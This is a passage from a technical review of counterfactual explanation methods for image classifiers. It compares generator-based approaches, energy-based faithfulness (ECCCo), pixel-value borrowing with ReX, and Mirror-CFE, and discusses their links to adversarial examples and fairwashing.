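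The OCT study didn't explain a classifier, but its result is relevant to DiME and DVCE because they also start from a partly noised image. Blood vessels and the thickness of the retinal layers help identify the eye in an OCT scan. If an edit changes these along with the disease, a classifier could respond to either. The network that recognizes eyes could help screen out such edits before doctors interpret them.

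### Confirming a finding without the generator

A case report of this kind gives researchers the hypothesis that the classifier responds to a specific, nameable feature. To confirm it, they need to measure the feature in real images or alter it without the generator.

To test whether eyeliner affects the classifier's output, researchers could have people label it in existing photographs, then compare the outputs for women with and without eyeliner who are similar in age and measured hemoglobin. This avoids using the generator, but women who wear eyeliner may differ in other visible ways. A better test would be to photograph the same women before and after they remove their makeup.

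Many medical features are harder to change. Researchers can't widen a patient's retinal veins before taking a photograph, so they would have to measure vein width in real images and account for differences in age, disease and camera. Lang and colleagues note that validating their hypotheses may require building such measurements by hand.

A few real images can sometimes be enough to confirm that a classifier is biased. The test set for collapsed lungs in the RadEdit study included only 16 real X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung, so Pérez-García and colleagues generated 628 edited ones. But if the biased classifier got three of the 16 right, a 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 7 to 43 percent, which is enough to show that it does far worse on such patients than its overall accuracy of 93 percent suggests.

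## Counterfactuals made without a separate generator

Some researchers would remove the generator altogether, which corrects every error in the linear example. The smallest change to the image itself that raises the score by 1 is $w/(w \cdot w)$. For the wrinkles-only classifier, this edit is $(1, 0)$, which adds no gray hair. For the classifier with weights $(0.2, 0, 1)$, which relies mostly on a date stamp, the edit is $(0.19, 0, 0.96)$, so by far the largest change is now to the stamp, which the generator could not draw.

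Without a generator, the smallest edit can rely on patterns that never occur in real photographs. Suppose the images have a fourth feature, a faint noise pattern that no camera produces, and the classifier happens to give it a weight of 10. Training did not correct this weight, because no training photograph contained the pattern. The smallest edit is now about $(0.002, 0, 0.01, 0.1)$, which is mostly noise and therefore an adversarial example. A generator would have prevented this edit for the same reason that it hid the date stamp. Neither feature varies in the generator's images, so both have a row of zeros in $S$, and a real feature that the generator missed looks the same in $S$ as a pattern that doesn't exist.

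### Directions that training leaves open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that if the data fill only a thin part of the input space, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on all the data but has almost any chosen gradient.

In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient changes from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender now seems irrelevant. A counterfactual search would suggest paying slightly less tax on the same income, which no applicant can do.

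Anders and colleagues recommend keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. Here that gives about $(0.9, 0.09, 0.03)$, and the gender component is again the largest. The best argument for keeping a generator is that a search without one may describe behavior that never occurs in use. For photographs, however, a model has to learn those directions from data, and any direction it misses will disappear from the explanation along with the noise.

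### Faithful to what the classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues want the realism of an edit to come from the classifier itself. They object that methods such as REVISE use a surrogate, a second model, to learn what the data look like. The edit may then look realistic even if the classifier has not learned this.

The experiment with the 9 and the 7 also compared REVISE and the pixel search with a method by Schut and colleagues that uses no surrogate. This method looks for images that the classifier labels with high confidence, assuming that such images are typical of their class. This classifier's confidence did not reliably indicate how typical an image was, and the result looked like an adversarial example.

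Since validity could not decide between the three edits, Altmeyer and colleagues define a faithful counterfactual as a sample from what the classifier has learned about the target class:

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. An ordinary classifier doesn't output such a distribution, but Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read one into it. The classifier computes a logit $f_y(x)$ for each class. If the negative logit counts as an energy, and images with low energy count as likely, then

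$$p_\theta(x \mid y) = \frac{\exp(f_y(x))}{Z_y}$$

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant $Z_y$ for images, but sampling doesn't require it. Langevin dynamics starts from a random image and repeats the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \nabla_x f_{y'}(x_j) + \varepsilon\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient raises the logit, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending at the same peak. (The formula in the paper has the energy where its gradient belongs, apparently a misprint.)

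Altmeyer and colleagues follow a common shortcut and set the noise separately from the step size. At their step size, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but they use 0.01. With so little noise, their 500 steps are close to plain gradient ascent, so the samples probably show the images the classifier scores highest instead of typical ones. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that sampling without noise finds only the peaks of the implied distribution, and that some feature visualization methods work this way.

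The unfaithfulness score is the average distance between an edit and $n$ of these samples $\hat{x}_i$:

$$\text{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{dist}(x', \hat{x}_i)$$

A matching implausibility score uses real training examples of the target class instead of samples.

The method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, ECCCo, adds two terms to the pixel search:

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') - \lambda_2\, f_{y'}(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

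The $\lambda_2$ term lowers the energy by raising the target logit. The $\lambda_3$ term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to determine which labels remain plausible for an image at a chosen error rate. $\Omega$ grows with the number of remaining labels, so the search avoids images with ambiguous classifier outputs. A variant, ECCCo+, searches only in the space of the data's leading principal components. This restriction acts as a linear generator, like the one in the earlier example, and Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some of the variation in the data.

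The table gives unfaithfulness first and implausibility second, and lower is better for both. Joint energy models are classifiers that also learn to model the data.

| Data and classifier | ECCCo | ECCCo+ | REVISE | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing records, ordinary networks | 3.69 / 1.94 | 3.88 / 1.20 | 3.96 / 0.58 | 4.04 / 1.13 |
| Housing records, joint energy models | 1.40 / 0.69 | 1.28 / 0.60 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 1.71 / 0.99 |
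| Digits, simple network | 0.243 / 0.420 | 0.246 / 0.306 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.247 / 0.344 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.248 / 0.387 | 0.248 / 0.310 | 0.248 / 0.301 | 0.249 / 0.335 |

The first row fits the argument well, since ECCCo stays closer to what the classifier has learned and REVISE stays closer to the real data. In the second row, REVISE is as faithful to the classifier as ECCCo, so by this measure a separate generator does little harm when the classifier has also learned the data.

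On digits, the unfaithfulness scores are nearly equal, at 0.243 and 0.248. The difference is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to support a strong claim about images.

The scores also seem unreliable. REVISE has the best implausibility score on the simple digit network, yet Altmeyer and colleagues say ECCCo+'s digits look much better. The implausibility score averages the distance to many examples, which favors images near the middle of a class, and these may be blurry. For one set of credit records, the appendix seems to list the same edits twice, with equal cost, implausibility and validity but unfaithfulness scores of 1.23 and 3.83.

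### Does a classifier contain a picture of its classes?

The definition of the implied distribution relies on information that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged but makes the implied distribution proportional to $\exp(f_y(x) + g(x))$. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that they use an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits.

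Suppose the wrinkles-only classifier has a logit of half the wrinkle value for "old" and minus half the wrinkle value for "young". Adding $g(x) = -\tfrac12 x^\top x$ to both logits implies that the average old and young faces differ by $(1, 0)$, while adding $g(x) = -\tfrac12 x^\top S^{-1} x$ implies that they differ by $(1, 0.8)$. The two resulting classifiers give the same probabilities for every photograph, but under the definition, the faithful edit includes gray hair only for the second.

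A joint energy model would learn something like the second function from faces in which wrinkles and gray hair occur together, so entanglement can enter an explanation without a separate generator. The edit $(1, 0.8)$ would be consistent with what that classifier had learned about faces, but it would misrepresent how the classifier decides.

A defender can reply that real networks don't have arbitrary functions added to their logits. Srinivas and Fleuret found that training a classifier to bring its implied distribution closer to the data made its gradients more structured and more useful as explanations. They conjecture that ordinary training partly does this by accident. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed images from logits and found that shifting all the logits together changed the contrast and sharpness of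 the reconstruction, although training doesn't reward encoding either in the part the logits share. That shared part evidently carries information about the image, but a logit can carry information, such as contrast, that doesn't affect the label.

The energy approach may work better for building classifiers than for auditing them. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates faithful counterfactuals during training and penalizes the classifier when they don't resemble real data, which reduced implausibility by up to 90 percent. Joint energy training lowered accuracy, with Grathwohl and colleagues' model reaching 92.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8 percent for a standard network. Neither approach helps an auditor explain a classifier that is already in use.

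### Borrowing pixel values from other images

Kelly and colleagues work with existing classifiers and do not aim for realism. They start from images that the classifier labels as diseased and use a tool called ReX to find the pixels that the label depends on. ReX covers parts of the image with a blank value, checks whether the label stays the same, and subdivides the parts that matter until it has a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. For what they call a complete explanation, covering those pixels must also change the label.

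To edit a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method does the following:

1. It finds the most similar diseased scan and collects the pixel values in that scan's explanation.
2. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either where the explanation was centered or where a clinician chooses.
3. It moves every pixel in the rectangle one step toward the nearest collected value and runs the classifier. It repeats this with larger steps, and then with larger rectangles, until the label flips or the edit exceeds a distance limit.
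4. It smooths the outline of the rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues' claim that every change is traceable to evidence the classifier has used is only partly true. Their method copies only a sorted list of values, without their arrangement, whereas an older family of methods, described in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), copies whole regions from an image of the other class. ReX established that certain pixels kept the label when they were in their original places, but this doesn't show that the same values matter when they fill a rectangle in another scan.

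Kelly and colleagues compared their method with GANterfactual, which uses a GAN, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model, both trained with default settings. They tested the methods on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labeled negative, sometimes wrongly. An edit counted as a success only if it flipped the label within a given distance of the original image.

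With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85 percent of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67 percent of the skin images within 0.48. It beat the other methods at these limits, but at larger distances on skin, both generators flipped more labels, as did pasting the explanation from the other image. The GAN flipped most of the brain labels, but each edited image differed from its original in pixel values by at least as much as 99 percent of image pairs in the dataset differ from each other. Its edits also closely resembled each other, which suggests it had learned one transformation and applied it to every scan.

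These are real failures of the two generators, though small datasets and default settings may have contributed. The comparison also favors small changes, so an adversarial attack would probably have easily outperformed the other methods. Kelly and colleagues did not include one, and they did not check whether the flipped predictions remain after blurring or also occur with a second classifier.

The case for doing without realism has some merit, since a hospital would want to know if a change unrelated to disease could make a classifier report a tumor. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, however, would count such an edit as faithful only if it was realistic.

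The objection to these edits is that they may work the same way as adversarial examples. By Freiesleben's criterion, a scan of a healthy brain that the classifier labels "tumor" after a meaningless edit is an adversarial example, because the label is wrong. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and bounded the distance between their solutions. Ordinary image classifiers generally have adversarial examples, so we learn little about a particular classifier by finding another one.

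The objection is weaker when the classifier has missed a tumor. If a small change at the tumor's location produces the correct label, the edited image is not misclassified, and it shows a clinician roughly how close the classifier came to detecting the tumor.

The edits to healthy scans are more relevant than scattered noise, because a faulty scanner might produce a similar patch of unusual brightness in use. A control could fill the same rectangle with values from random parts of healthy scans. If the label flipped as often, the explanations from ReX would contribute nothing. Kelly and colleagues report no such control, and they leave for future work whether clinicians find the edits useful.

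### Choosing the edit inside the classifier

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) criticize methods that rely on additional encoders and generators. Their method, Mirror-CFE, computes the edit inside the classifier but still needs another network to turn the result into an image.

Many classifiers end with a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features $z$, and a flat boundary separates any two classes in that feature space. Mirror-CFE treats the boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight toward their reflection:

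$$z_k = z - 2k\, \frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. At $k = 0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k = 1$ the two classes have swapped confidences. Up to this point the result depends only on the classifier and the photograph.

However, a person can't look at $z_k$ directly, so a decoder has to turn it into an image. Chowdhury and colleagues train the decoder on the dataset with an adversarial loss, as in a GAN. It is a separate generator by any ordinary definition. DiDAE's diffusion decoder plays a similar role for the features of a frozen foundation model.

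Mirror-CFE constrains its decoder more than most methods do. One loss compares $z_k$ with the classifier's features for the finished image, and another compares the intended class probabilities with the actual ones, which differed by less than 3 percentage points on average. A mask also directs the changes to regions that matter for the two classes. If the classifier's features encode gray hair, the first loss will penalize a decoder that adds it by mistake. But a classifier that doesn't use gray hair may not encode it. The decoder can then add gray hair whenever that makes a wrinkled face look more realistic, so the bias can return for attributes the classifier doesn't use.

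The decoder can also produce adversarial examples. When Chowdhury and colleagues used a simple loss to keep edits close to the original, the decoder learned to flip labels by adding invisible noise. They replaced this loss with one that keeps distances between images roughly in proportion to distances between their features. This helped, but they still describe the first image past the boundary as adversarial in their blood-cell example and in two of their three clothing examples. Continuing to $k = 1$ produced more visible changes.

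Their blur test did not detect this. After blurring, 99 percent of those first images still had the target label, for both blood cells and clothing, as did 99 percent of the blood-cell images made with PGD, a standard adversarial attack. Keeping the target label after blurring is therefore weak evidence that an edit is meaningful, at least with the blur they used.

The comparison with REVISE is hard to interpret because REVISE flipped only 2 percent of the digit labels here, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues report 85 to 96 percent, depending on the classifier. The classifiers and digit pairs differed, but a gap this large suggests that the search settings matter a great deal.

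### Which questions each approach can answer

Removing the generator removes its gaps and correlations, but also the restriction to images that the classifier will be given in use. Methods with and without a separate generator therefore suit different questions.

| Question | Approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What small change flips the label? | Pixel search, or the method of Kelly and colleagues | The change may never occur in use |
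| What does the classifier associate with a class? | ECCCo | The association may not affect the label |
| How would the classifier's final features have to change? | The first step of Mirror-CFE | Seeing the change requires a decoder |
| What realistic change flips the label? | A separate generator | It may omit features the classifier uses and add ones it ignores |

Someone worried about deliberate attacks needs an answer to the first question, because an attacker doesn't have to use realistic images. A hospital that wants to know which of its own patients' images a classifier will misclassify is mostly asking the last question.

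An auditor could also search for counterfactuals to the same photograph with and without a generator. If a feature appears only in the edit made without the generator, either the generator cannot draw it or it never occurs in real images. The auditor can often tell which by searching the classifier's real inputs for the feature. For example, this search would find date stamps but not the noise pattern.
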